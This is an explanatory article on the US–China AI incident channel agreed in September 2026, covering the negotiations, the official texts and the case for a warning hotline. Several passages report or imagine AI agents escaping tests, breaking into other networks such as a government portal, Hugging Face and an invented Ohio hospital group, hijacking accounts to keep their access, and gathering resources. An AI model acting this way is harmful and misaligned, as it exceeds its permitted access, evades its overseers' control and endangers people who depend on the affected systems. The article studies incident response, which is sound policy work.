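# The US–China AI incident hotline agreed in September 2026

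## What was agreed in September 2026 and where it stands

The US–China AI incident channel is a planned direct link through which the two governments would warn each other about serious incidents involving artificial intelligence. They agreed to set it up in September 2026, during President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. They also agreed to hold talks, called the AI Dialogue, on the risks and benefits of AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had proposed the channel to Chinese officials a few days before Xi arrived.

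Press reports often call the channel a hotline, which is a standing direct link between governments for use in a crisis, by voice, text or video. A hotline is useful because the line, the equipment and the people at both ends are in place before anything goes wrong, so officials do not spend the first hours of an emergency working out whom to contact. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) noted that some had likened the AI channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. In the official texts, the two governments promise only a "bilateral communication channel", which could turn out to be a telephone, a secure text link, or two offices that hold each other's contact details.

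The incident channel would carry notifications, which are messages telling the other government that an incident has happened or is under way. Suppose an AI agent (a model that takes actions by itself, such as running commands or using websites) escapes from a test at an American company and gets into a computer network in China. The people defending that network see an intrusion from the United States and cannot tell whether a spy agency sent it. Washington could use the channel to tell Beijing that a runaway program was responsible, which company had been testing it, and how far the company had got in shutting it down. Something similar happened to Australia in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a government portal. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), an article on ChinaTechNews.com, gives that case as part of the background to the agreement.

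The AI Dialogue is separate from the incident channel. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business and technology site, describes the dialogue as scheduled talks whose agenda officials contest, and the channel as a line used only after something has gone wrong, and only to pass on facts. Officials had already held the dialogue once when the two presidents announced it, but the channel was still a plan.

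### Earlier talks, and whether September's were the "first"

American and Chinese experts have talked about AI for years. In 2019 Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, opened a dialogue on AI and international security. According to Huxiu, scholars spoke while officials listened. The two governments first held their own talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Joe Biden. Those talks covered the risks of military AI.

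In November 2024, at Biden's last meeting with Xi, the two presidents agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a short paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites Politico's report of this as an agreement on "AI and Nukes". The agreement was a statement of principle, with no mechanism to implement it and no duty for either government to tell the other anything.

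The official talks then lapsed. Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre, dated the last official AI dialogue to May 2024. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) found the gap of more than two years remarkable, given how fast AI was developing and how many incidents involving frontier models, the most capable of their time, were coming to light.

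Relations began to improve in May 2026, when President Donald Trump visited Beijing. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) described the trip as the first visit to China by a US president since 2017. On 19 May, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that the two leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) described this as an agreement to launch a new round of talks on AI safety. That is more accurate than calling the talks the first, because the two governments had already discussed AI in Geneva.

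By July officials were planning a session for September, before Xi's visit, but had not fixed the dates. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), relying on Reuters, described it as the first US–China dialogue on AI under the Trump administration, which is accurate as far as the record since January 2025 shows. According to Huxiu, China's commerce ministry called it the first formal dialogue on AI under the economic and trade consultation mechanism, the standing series of talks in which the two countries bargain over tariffs. A headline in Chinese media on 24 September left out that qualifier and quoted the ministry as saying only that the two sides had held their "first dialogue" on AI, which wrongly implies that the earlier Geneva talks never happened.

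The claim is true with the qualifier, and it also reflects changes since 2024. AI had become part of the trade talks, and the Treasury Secretary was now responsible for it on the American side.

### From proposal to agreement, 20 to 26 September

Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York on Sunday 20 September. The talks lasted eight hours, according to Huxiu. They spent much of the time on trade, and agreed to put into operation a new Board of Trade that Trump and Xi had discussed in May.

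Afterwards Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. He compared AI to "any cross-border activity" and said that more transparency between the world's two leading AI powers was very important. He also said he wanted a shared vision of "common goals and common threats". *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) gives the fullest account of these remarks.

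The Chinese account of the same meeting was much less detailed. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua, described the exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive. Sedensky observed that Xinhua mentioned issues "relating to AI" without giving specifics. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported the next morning that Beijing had not said whether it accepted the proposal. According to Huxiu, Greer told reporters that the negotiators had also kept American export controls on chips out of the discussion. Huxiu considers the omission deliberate and argues that the two governments could agree on a way to report accidents because they had set aside their competition.

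Washington had not settled its own position either, and for several days the incident hotline remained a Treasury proposal awaiting Trump's approval. *Trump to decide whether to green light US-China artificial intelligence 'hotline' agreement* (Lawrence and Nitzberg, 2026) reported on 21 September, citing unnamed sources, that the decision still lay with him. Trump had resisted calls to slow AI development, arguing that this would help China catch up, so his approval was not assured. Secretary of State Marco Rubio also lowered expectations, describing the hotline as still at the conceptual stage, according to Huxiu.

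Bessent's description had meanwhile grown firmer. He said that he and He Lifeng had *agreed* on a formal communication mechanism, including an emergency line for AI safety incidents. On 24 September a New York Times reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether China had agreed to this. Guo Jiakun replied that China had already published information on the trade consultations, and suggested putting specific questions to the Chinese department responsible. *中美是否同意建立关于AI安全的紧急联络热线？* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai, records the exchange.

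Huxiu interprets Guo's answer as China accepting the dialogue but declining the hotline, because Beijing feared that Washington alone would define what counts as a reportable incident. That worry may well be real, but the timing allows a simpler explanation. Yicai posted its report at 15:33 in Beijing, or 3:33 a.m. in Washington, and Trump and Xi were to hold their talks later that day. A spokesman had little reason to confirm something the two presidents had yet to announce. Two days later, China accepted the channel in writing, in a sentence that Huxiu itself quotes.

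At the meeting with Trump on Thursday 24 September, Xi said that the two sides could continue their AI dialogue, exchange views on "risks and benefits", and together guard against the misuse of AI. Both official texts include the phrase about risks and benefits. The White House posted its fact sheet on the visit, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), at 11:29 p.m. Washington time on Friday 25 September. China's text came out in Chinese less than five hours later, and an English translation followed the same day.

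The channel went from a first public mention to a presidential agreement in five days, which probably explains much of what the agreement lacks. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* (2026), a commentary from a Chinese social media account close to the state broadcaster, quotes people involved in China's negotiating effort as saying that time had been very tight and that the two countries planned to take up the specific issues in November.

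### The two texts side by side

Each government published its own text, with a three-sentence passage on AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes the American passage, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the official English version of the Chinese one.

| | US text, 25 September | Chinese text, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
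| The dialogue | "established the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "agree on the establishment of the China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Its next session | "will occur by November 2026" | "will occur in November 2026" |
| The channel | "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "agree to establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The two governments described the channel in the same words, except for the name of the technology. Both agreed *to establish* it, but neither gave a date, defined an incident, named an office or specified what should follow a message. The channel is seventh of the eight points in the Chinese list, between cooperation against drug trafficking and the arrival of two giant pandas at Zoo Atlanta.

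The dialogue was more settled than the channel. The American text says the two countries had already "established" it, whereas the Chinese text says they agreed to do so. The Chinese original, reproduced in Xinhua's *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026), uses the same verb phrase for the dialogue and the channel, 同意建立, "agree to establish". That wording alone would give the two the same status, but both governments also wrote of a *next* exchange, which makes sense only if they counted the New York talks as an earlier one. An even smaller difference is that the American text says "by November" and the Chinese "in November". A session in October would have satisfied only the American wording, but one in November would satisfy both on any ordinary reading.

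"SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for all AI. Trump announced the change at the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September, two days after the New York talks, saying that "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake, according to Huxiu. An executive order of 29 September directed federal agencies to use the new term but left the legal definition of AI unchanged, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). Researchers normally use "superintelligence" only for AI that far surpasses humans. But an "SI incident" in the White House text means the same as an "AI incident" in the Chinese one, so the channel isn't limited to some future catastrophe.

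China's public statements do not show that it accepted the new name, although the White House announced that it had. *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026) and *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) both repeated the claim that the two leaders had agreed to use it. The Chinese government used "AI" in its English text and the ordinary Chinese word, 人工智能, in the original. When a reporter asked about the American term, the foreign ministry replied that China respected the American side's wording, which falls well short of adopting it. The most likely explanation is that Xi did not object to Washington's choice of words and the White House reported this as an agreement.

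Press accounts described the deal inaccurately. The headline of Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026) understated it, since the talks had already started on 20 September and the channel was a separate commitment. The ChinaTechNews.com headline overstated it by announcing the "creation" of a nuclear-style hotline when none had been created. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press story, combined the channel and the dialogue in one sentence, implying that the incident line was for discussing risks and benefits.

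According to the same story, the Chinese government added in a closing paragraph after its eight points that the two militaries had agreed to conclude a memorandum of understanding on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. Most accounts of the AI agreement leave this out. Different people are responsible for the military undertaking, and the text does not connect it to AI, but an AI incident with military consequences could in principle be handled under either arrangement. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability between the two countries more durable. The AP's own assessment of the summit was more reserved. It reported no major breakthroughs and said the Chinese statement gave few details.

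### November and what comes next

On 28 September, two days after China published its text, Guo Jiakun told reporters that Beijing was ready to keep communicating with Washington through the intergovernmental AI dialogue "and other frameworks". Xinhua's Japanese-language report, *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026), does not record him mentioning the incident channel. This was hardly a retreat, since China had already agreed to the channel in writing, but it fits a pattern in which Chinese officials spoke readily about the talks and left the Americans to discuss the channel.

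The November session was supposed to work out the details. Yuyuan Tantian set out an agenda that began with a shared way of classifying AI risks, arguing that two governments with different ideas of a "major risk" cannot coordinate on much else. It then listed rules on which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what should happen when one side fails to report. It also called for more countries to have a voice in the discussion. This was a commentator's list of possible directions, based on conversations with people on both sides, and the two governments had not adopted it. But it shows how much the September text left open. Deadlines and consequences for failing to report would be a much greater commitment than a hotline alone.

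Bessent returned to the subject on 10 November, in a speech in New York to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations. Most attention went to his statement on trade that the American aim was "to de-risk, not to decouple", which Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) reported from the Treasury's release. On AI, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported him as saying that the new dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release and ways of keeping human judgment in command. He also said they had agreed to establish a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. The same report recalled that Trump, at the September summit, had been reluctant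 to add new guardrails that might make the United States lose its lead.

Bessent's description had changed slightly since September, when he proposed a mechanism for incidents that could affect national security. He now spoke of "serious incidents". EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) interprets this to mean that each side should be able to send prompt warnings about incidents involving *its own* models. If that is right, the channel is mainly for reporting one's own accidents, and only secondarily for asking about the other side's. The official texts don't rule out either use.

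Bessent did not announce that the channel was open. Sputnik's *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026), a Chinese-language report by the Russian state agency, has him saying that Washington and Beijing *are setting up* the channel. A Chinese translation of an English speech is poor evidence of the tense he used, but the other reports agree that the work was unfinished in the second week of November. The summary at the top of The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) describes a new dialogue in Shenzhen as creating the alert channel. The fuller reports of the speech do not support that. In them, Bessent said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue.

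"Shenzhen" could refer to either of two meetings. Trump and Xi were to meet there around the leaders' summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) on 18 and 19 November. The AI Dialogue was to hold its next session the same month, and Huxiu placed that in Shenzhen too, although neither official text names a city. A conversation between the presidents that touched on AI would not by itself have been the session the negotiators promised, because officials need hours to work out the details of a notification system.

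On 17 November, the day before the APEC summit, EconoTimes still listed the AI talks as due and noted that public statements did not reveal who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. A week later, five days after the summit closed, a picture caption in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri in the Chinese business magazine Caixin, also listed the next dialogue for November. The caption does not establish whether the talks took place. They may have slipped to the last week of the month, or they may have been held without publicity while an editor reused the wording from September.

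The firmest evidence of the channel's status is Bessent's speech, in which he described it as an agreement still to be carried out. As of early December 2026, the two governments have agreed on an incident channel but have not shown that it works.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, which would be their fourth meeting of the year. In September each said he intended to attend the summit the other was hosting. Neither AI passage links the channel to the Miami meeting, where they will also have tariffs and rare earths to discuss. Setting a date to open the line or naming the two offices would be real progress.

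The lack of such an announcement would not be strong evidence that the channel had stalled. The presidents agreed in May to hold an AI dialogue, and it first met in September. The Board of Trade took the same four months to go from an idea in Beijing to a working body. At that pace, the incident channel would open in late January 2027, some weeks after the leaders' meeting in Florida.

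## The case for a warning channel

Advocates of the incident channel think it could keep an accident from turning into a conflict and would place very little burden on either side. They do not expect it to make AI systems safer or to slow the race between the two countries. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, treats the channel as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary, non-binding step that makes rivals more transparent to each other and so lowers the risk of accidental escalation. Unlike arms control, the channel comes with no inspections or penalties and leaves the balance of AI power unchanged.

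The channel's modest scope helps explain why even people who would oppose a treaty like the idea. R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* (2026), a commentary from a free-market think tank in Washington, opposes any enforceable limit on American AI firms but accepts crisis channels, on the grounds that they would not constrain American development. Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh (2026), in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, call a voluntary notification system one of the cheapest tools either government has. Both work at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that was developing such a proposal before Washington made its own.

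### How a message could prevent retaliation

The advocates' main worry is misattribution, which means blaming an event on the wrong actor or motive. Their argument runs in four steps:

1. An AI system from one country does harm in the other, although neither government ordered it. It may have escaped from a test or malfunctioned, or criminals may have stolen it.
2. The victims see an intrusion, or a military machine, that comes from a rival. An accident can leave much the same traces as an attack, and the rival employs people who carry out attacks on purpose.
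3. Leaders have little time. The damage is spreading, the public wants a culprit, and waiting looks dangerous if a second blow may be on its way.
4. The other government sends a notification explaining what happened. The victim's leaders now have a rival explanation, with details they can check, and a reason to hold off while they check them.

Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, describe how OpenAI's models compromised another AI company's systems during a badly contained security test in the summer of 2026. They are more worried by research from the University of Toronto, which showed in June that publicly available models running on local machines could power a worm (a program that copies itself from device to device) that changes its strategy as it spreads. Such a worm could cross a border without anyone choosing the target.

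Elmgren and Koh find the existing lines between the two governments lacking in speed, expertise, procedure and resilience. The Defense Telephone Link, which has connected the two defence ministries since 2008, needs 48 hours' notice to set up a call, which is too slow if leaders must decide within a day. The officials who answer a general-purpose hotline may also be unable to assess a report of an AI incident. "One of our agents has escaped" means little to someone who cannot ask what access the agent had or whether copies of it are still running. And because AI incidents are new, the two governments have no shared definitions for them.

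Chinese advocates make a similar argument. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University said in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) that named contacts, agreed classes of incident and emergency procedures would help both sides establish facts and intentions early in a crisis. He thinks the two governments need only recognise that they share a vulnerability, which they can do without first trusting each other. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, said in the same article that the AI talks would become substantive only after the two sides had built trust. Sun's position seems stronger for a warning line, because governments that fully trusted each other would need one much less. Chen's position fits the more sensitive subjects he had in mind, such as AI weapons.

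### Two scenarios from 2024

The best-known version of the proposal, *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (Ruhl, 2024), predates the agreement by more than two years. Ruhl wrote it just after the Geneva talks, while managing a fund for global catastrophic risks at the charity Founders Pledge. Its model is the Cold War hotline. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Soviet embassy in Washington sent its telegrams by messenger, and the ambassador later recalled praying that the young man would not stop on the way to chat with a girl. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a direct link the following year. Their 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents stressed the need to report them over the hotline and also covered warnings of planned missile launches.

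In Ruhl's first scenario, one of the thousands of autonomous military systems that the United States planned to deploy malfunctions in the South China Sea or loses contact with the rest of its swarm. Chinese forces see an American machine behaving aggressively or inexplicably, and the US military wants to tell them that the behavior is unintended.

This fits the four steps exactly, but it is unclear whether the channel agreed in September would carry the message, because the militaries have their own line and are negotiating a separate memorandum on crisis communication. Ruhl suggests that an explicit agreement to discuss AI incidents on existing hotlines could substitute for a new one. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* (Godek and Elmgren, 2026), another IAPS proposal, would also adapt the existing defence channels to deal with military AI in the physical world.

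In the other scenario, neither country is at fault. China learns that a third state's leading civilian AI lab has trained a highly advanced system that has begun to behave strangely, accumulating resources on the world's stock markets and trying to get into systems linked to critical infrastructure. China may want to call Washington, and Ruhl writes that the two countries may have only minutes to work together.

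Ruhl's scenario hardly involves misattribution. It calls for the two governments to pool information and act together, which requires far more of a hotline than passing on an explanation. They would have to agree within minutes on what the system was and what to shut down, and they could do that only if they had prepared for it. The scenario is therefore a better argument for joint planning than for a hotline. The part about strange behaviour has since become more plausible, though. In the OpenAI test that Matias and Zhang recall, about 700 agents joined the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

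Ruhl suggested that an "AI Incidents Measures Agreement", modeled on the 1971 agreement, could also require each country to announce major training runs and new AI-enabled military systems in advance. The September texts contain no such requirement.

### A hospital network, hour by hour

The following case is invented. A company in Hangzhou is testing an AI agent that looks for security holes, inside a network that is supposed to have no outside connection but has one. The agent gets into the network of an Ohio hospital group that uses the same scheduling software as the test. It is 2 a.m. on a winter night in Ohio and 3 p.m. in Hangzhou. The agent changes the administrators' passwords to keep its access.

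By the end of the first hour, eleven hospitals have lost their schedules and laboratory results, and the night staff are working on paper. In the second hour, ambulances start taking patients elsewhere, and an engineer in Hangzhou notices machines in the agent's logs that are not part of the test. In the third hour, the company stops the agent and calls a government regulator, but this does not restore the changed passwords in Ohio. Meanwhile, a security firm hired by the hospitals traces the intrusion to China and finds methods that resemble those of a known state hacking group. The agent had learned them from published reports on that group.

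Up to this point a channel makes no difference. The two versions part in the fourth hour.

| Hour | Without a channel | With a channel |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Washington receives the security firm's report: Chinese origin, state-like methods, no ransom demand. | Washington receives the same report. Beijing's duty officer sends a notification with the time of the escape, the addresses the agent used and the accounts it changed. |
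| 6 | White House staff discuss three explanations (a state, criminals, an accident) and have evidence only for the first. Officials in Beijing know the truth and are arguing over who may tell the Americans. | The hospitals' technicians have compared the addresses and accounts with their own logs, and they match. White House staff have evidence for an accident and ask Beijing for the full record. |
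| 9 | A patient dies after a long ambulance ride. Television reports blame China. | The technicians have reset the right accounts, and the first hospitals are back online. The patient may still have died. |
| 12 | The president approves an operation against the servers in China that officials believe responsible. | The president protests publicly and demands compensation. |
| 15 | Chinese defenders detect an American intrusion, and this one really is a state attack. | Engineers from both countries are on a call about leftover copies of the agent. |
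| 20 | China's embassy delivers an explanation, which now looks like an excuse. | The last hospitals reopen their systems. |

In the right-hand column, the notification gives American officials a reason to doubt that China attacked, and it identifies the accounts technicians need to reset. Resetting the accounts requires much less trust. Even if a suspicious official in Washington still thought the "test" was a cover for spying, the hospitals would recover sooner because the list of accounts was accurate. Advocates usually put the calming effect first, but the practical help may be more dependable.

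The example also assumes conditions that favor the channel. The engineer noticed the escape within two hours, the company reported it immediately, and an official in Beijing had the authority and courage to tell Washington that a Chinese company was to blame.

### The outages of November 2026

A run of failures between 11 and 17 November 2026 gives mixed evidence on whether American leaders would suspect a foreign state so quickly. First, email and other Microsoft 365 services failed worldwide. On the 13th, a fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network led to the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. On the 16th, a software bug delayed payments at JPMorgan Chase. The next day, several Apple services went down, as did an internal network that the National Security Agency (NSA) uses for classified communications. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*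 (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) traces the failures to updates, patches and malfunctions, and reports that the government and the companies found no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the failures.

Many people suspected that the outages were deliberate. Matthews (2026), in *MAGA questions Trump administration after wave of tech outages*, quotes the activist Laura Loomer, who called the failures "very clearly a coordinated cyber attack". Senator Josh Hawley said that if this was a coincidence, it was the greatest in history. Senator John Kennedy thought hackers had caused some of the failures but conceded that he had no evidence of coordination. Tangermann (2026), in *The Trump Administration Is Absolutely Flailing*, reports that shoppers began panic-buying.

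Senior officials were calmer. On 17 November Marco Rubio, who is also national security adviser, said there was "zero evidence" that hackers, criminals or another nation-state had been involved in the failures (Tucker and Toropin, 2026, *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down*). The homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said it was 98 per cent certain that this was not a cyberattack. That left some doubt six days after the first failure, even though every affected organisation was willing to help.

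AI did play an indirect part. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some NSA systems had failed to come back up after staff patched holes in PHP, a programming language behind much of the web. AI tools had helped to find those holes. But an official who dismissed every failure that month as an accident would have been wrong about two real attacks. Hackers planted malicious code through Optimizely, whose software runs on many large websites, and researchers found it in scripts associated with 178 organisations. Someone also broke into an unclassified CIA system, and the public does not know who.

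The week shows how readily people mistake a string of accidents for an attack. It is weaker evidence that a government would make the same mistake, since the officials who could have ordered retaliation judged the outages correctly. They had an advantage that is missing from the hypothetical Ohio hospital case, because the faults lay in American systems that their owners could inspect. For the same reason, China would have had little to report through the incident channel. It could have denied involvement, but it had no accident of its own to explain.

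The timing also helped, because Trump was travelling in Asia and landed in Shenzhen on 18 November for talks with Xi and Vladimir Putin (Stan 2026, *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*). If the same failures had come during a naval standoff near Taiwan, 98 per cent might have been much less reassuring, and a quick way to ask Beijing a question would have been more useful.

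### Talking before the first crisis

Buying the equipment for a hotline is easier than getting people to use it. A duty officer who has never used the line and does not know who is at the other end will probably hesitate to admit that a company from their own country has just shut down a foreign hospital. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American non-profit, has made this its main point about the channel. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argued in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before an AI crisis comes. They published the paper on the day the September summit ended, a few hours before the White House announced the agreement.

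In April 2026, IST's chief trust officer, Steven Kelly, a retired FBI agent and former White House cybersecurity official, spent six days in Shanghai and Beijing with two other American researchers. Their subject was loss of control, the risk that AI systems become too autonomous and capable for people to oversee and correct. Kelly presented a method that IST had adapted from intelligence work, in which analysts look for early signs that control is slipping. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) describes the trip and recommends more such exchanges to test frameworks with Chinese counterparts, build relationships and find common ground before officials negotiate. It argues that working with China on this risk is a strategic choice, not a concession.

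IST's *Responding to the Unknown* shows why officials might need the practice. It describes a simulation that began with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a frontier AI lab, followed by signs of foreign interference. Unlike in the hospital case, a country whose *own* AI has gone wrong may be tempted to blame a foreign power. The foreign government could hardly send a useful notification about an accident it didn't know about, but officials who already spoke regularly with their counterparts could at least ask them about the signs of interference.

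IAPS researchers Godek and Elmgren propose a standing body in which the two governments would agree on definitions, exchange routine information about AI risks, set notification procedures, and review each incident afterwards. They borrow its structure from the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss safety at sea. In their reading, past dialogues lasted when meetings were regular, the scope was narrow, and both sides benefited.

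Elmgren and Koh add that both sides should keep the line "warm" with non-emergency messages and use it only for technical facts, not for accusations or intelligence. That restriction probably makes a warning easier to send, since an official can report that a system escaped at a certain time without first settling who was to blame. They also would not wait for each country to have a good system for collecting incident reports at home, because that could take too long.

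If these proposals are right, the AI Dialogue matters as much as the hotline, because it is the only part of the September agreement that could let the people at each end of the hotline get to know each other.

### What the case depends on

A government can send a warning only if it knows that something has gone wrong, which is less certain with AI than it was with nuclear weapons. Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, points out that nuclear arsenals, unlike most AI risk, sit in known places under chains of command. Even the leading AI companies can miss their own accidents. According to Matias and Zhang, after the OpenAI break-in, developers found similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed.

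The government must then choose to send the warning, the message must arrive before the other side acts, and the leaders who receive it must give it some credence. If there were five such conditions, including an answer at the other end, and each had an independent 80% chance of being met, a warning would succeed about one time in three. These figures are only illustrative, but they show why advocates put so much emphasis on the hotline's low cost. That success rate would be poor for an expensive defence system but very good for an office with a secure link and a few staff on each side.

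Advocates worry most about whether anyone will answer. Ruhl writes that both parties will have to use the hotline, not just set it up. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the mechanism was within easy reach and that the question was whether the two countries would use it effectively.

One encouraging precedent is a call from the autumn of 2020, after American officials learned that the Chinese military feared a surprise attack before the US election. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, reportedly used the Defense Telephone Link to assure his Chinese counterpart that none was coming. War on the Rocks, an American website on military affairs, counts the call as a success, though it reports that Chinese officials usually suspend communication in a crisis. Ruhl is more cautious about what such cases can prove, since most crisis calls are secret and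 nobody can know what would have happened in 2020 without the line. Still, Milley's message was almost exactly the kind that advocates want the incident channel to carry, though it could reassure Beijing only because someone there answered the call.

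## What each government wants from the channel

Both governments have said publicly why they want the channel, and their reasons affect how willing their officials would be to send a warning or act on one. Bessent and Trump have given most of the American reasons, and they often seem to be describing different policies. China's reasons are part of a larger argument about who may build and use AI.

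### Washington: warnings without new rules

Bessent gave his fullest explanation in an interview a week after the summit. *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) reports that Bessent and He Lifeng had discussed AI agents that nobody controls, and non-state actors who might use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons. In both cases the danger comes from outside the two governments, so each can warn the other without admitting to a hostile act. Such warnings would put into practice the "transparency" between the two leading AI powers that Bessent had called for in September.

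Much of Bessent's worry concerns Chinese technology. China's leading developers release many open models, which anyone can download, adapt and run. Bessent said that such a model might be 80 or 90 per cent as powerful as an American one, have no guardrails and spread anywhere in the world. He also said the Chinese had not realised how powerful their own open models were. He thought they had begun to realise this after incidents such as one in which Kimi, a Chinese model, sent sensitive Chinese data to the American company Anthropic. This is an American negotiator's account of his counterparts' views, and it supports his proposal, so it deserves some caution.

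Trump is more concerned with winning the AI race. At the United Nations on 22 September, he rejected what he called a "globalist scheme" to rein in AI and promised that the United States would win (Revell 2026, *Trump rebrands AI, rejects 'globalist scheme' to control tech*). Two days later, on the morning of his talks with Xi, he posted that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is". He added that America's guardrail was the Department of Justice (Roytburg 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*), presumably meaning that prosecutors could deal with abuses under existing law.

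On 26 September, hours after the two governments announced the channel, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". He compared warnings about AI to climate change, which he has called a hoax. He also said, "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot", according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), an Al Jazeera report. He has long argued that slowing down would help China catch up (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent: US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China*).

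That argument works better against an American slowdown that China does not join than against a limit that both countries accept and can check. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, requested something closer to the shared limit at the UN Security Council on 23 September. He wanted small agreements first, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then ways for governments to verify each other's promises, and then a global alert system. The incident channel resembles the alert system, but it covers only two countries and lacks the verification.

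### Do Trump and Bessent agree?

A hotline used only for warnings is compatible with the policy Bessent calls "safe acceleration", because telling Beijing that something has gone wrong doesn't require any company to train a smaller model or delay a release. In an interview with Axios, Bessent said that government reviews of new models were voluntary and that the labs had to accept responsibility, though the administration could intervene if one forged ahead despite safety concerns. When the interviewer raised AI executives' warnings that they could lose control of their models, he replied that "they should slow down". This policy leaves accidents possible, which is a reason to have a hotline.

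Bessent said in November that Trump had directed the AI Dialogue, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Bessent therefore does not seem to have been acting alone.

Bessent and Trump also both believe that America is ahead, but they draw different lessons from it. Bessent told CNBC in May that he did not think there would be any talks on AI if China were leading. He said the United States would write its own best practices and values into the rules and "roll those out to the world" (The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). So for Bessent the lead is a reason to negotiate now, while Washington can set the terms. But Trump said in September that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other".

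This disagreement will matter when officials decide what a notification should contain. Suppose an American frontier model escapes from a test and gets into Chinese networks. Chinese engineers would want to know which security holes it can exploit and whether it can copy itself, and honest answers would reveal what the best American models can do. Exchanging testing methods, as Bessent hopes the countries will, would also give away information about the models, because a company's tests show what it fears its models might be able to do. Bessent said in November that the two countries had to reconcile competition with "the responsibilities of leadership" and should have no illusions about their differences (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)), but he did not explain how much an American official could tell Beijing.

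Roytburg sees the proposal as an early sign that the administration's public posture and private diplomacy do not fully match. The tone does seem inconsistent, but the policies conflict less than the speeches do, provided the messages stay short. A more practical worry is that an official who has heard the president compare fears about AI to a hoax may not want to tell Beijing that an American system is out of control.

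### Beijing: human control and access to technology

Xi said beside Trump at the White House on 24 September that the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to "ensure that development of AI is always under human control". Roytburg notes that this closely followed the language used at the Security Council the day before, when the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and Pakistan's foreign minister both spoke of keeping control. China had already taken this position in its Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles from October 2023 that asked developers to keep AI under human control. Xi had also agreed with Biden in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

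The 2023 document also opposes attempts to obstruct other countries' AI development. Chinese officials have continued to argue both that AI needs safeguards and that no country should use safety as a reason to withhold the technology.

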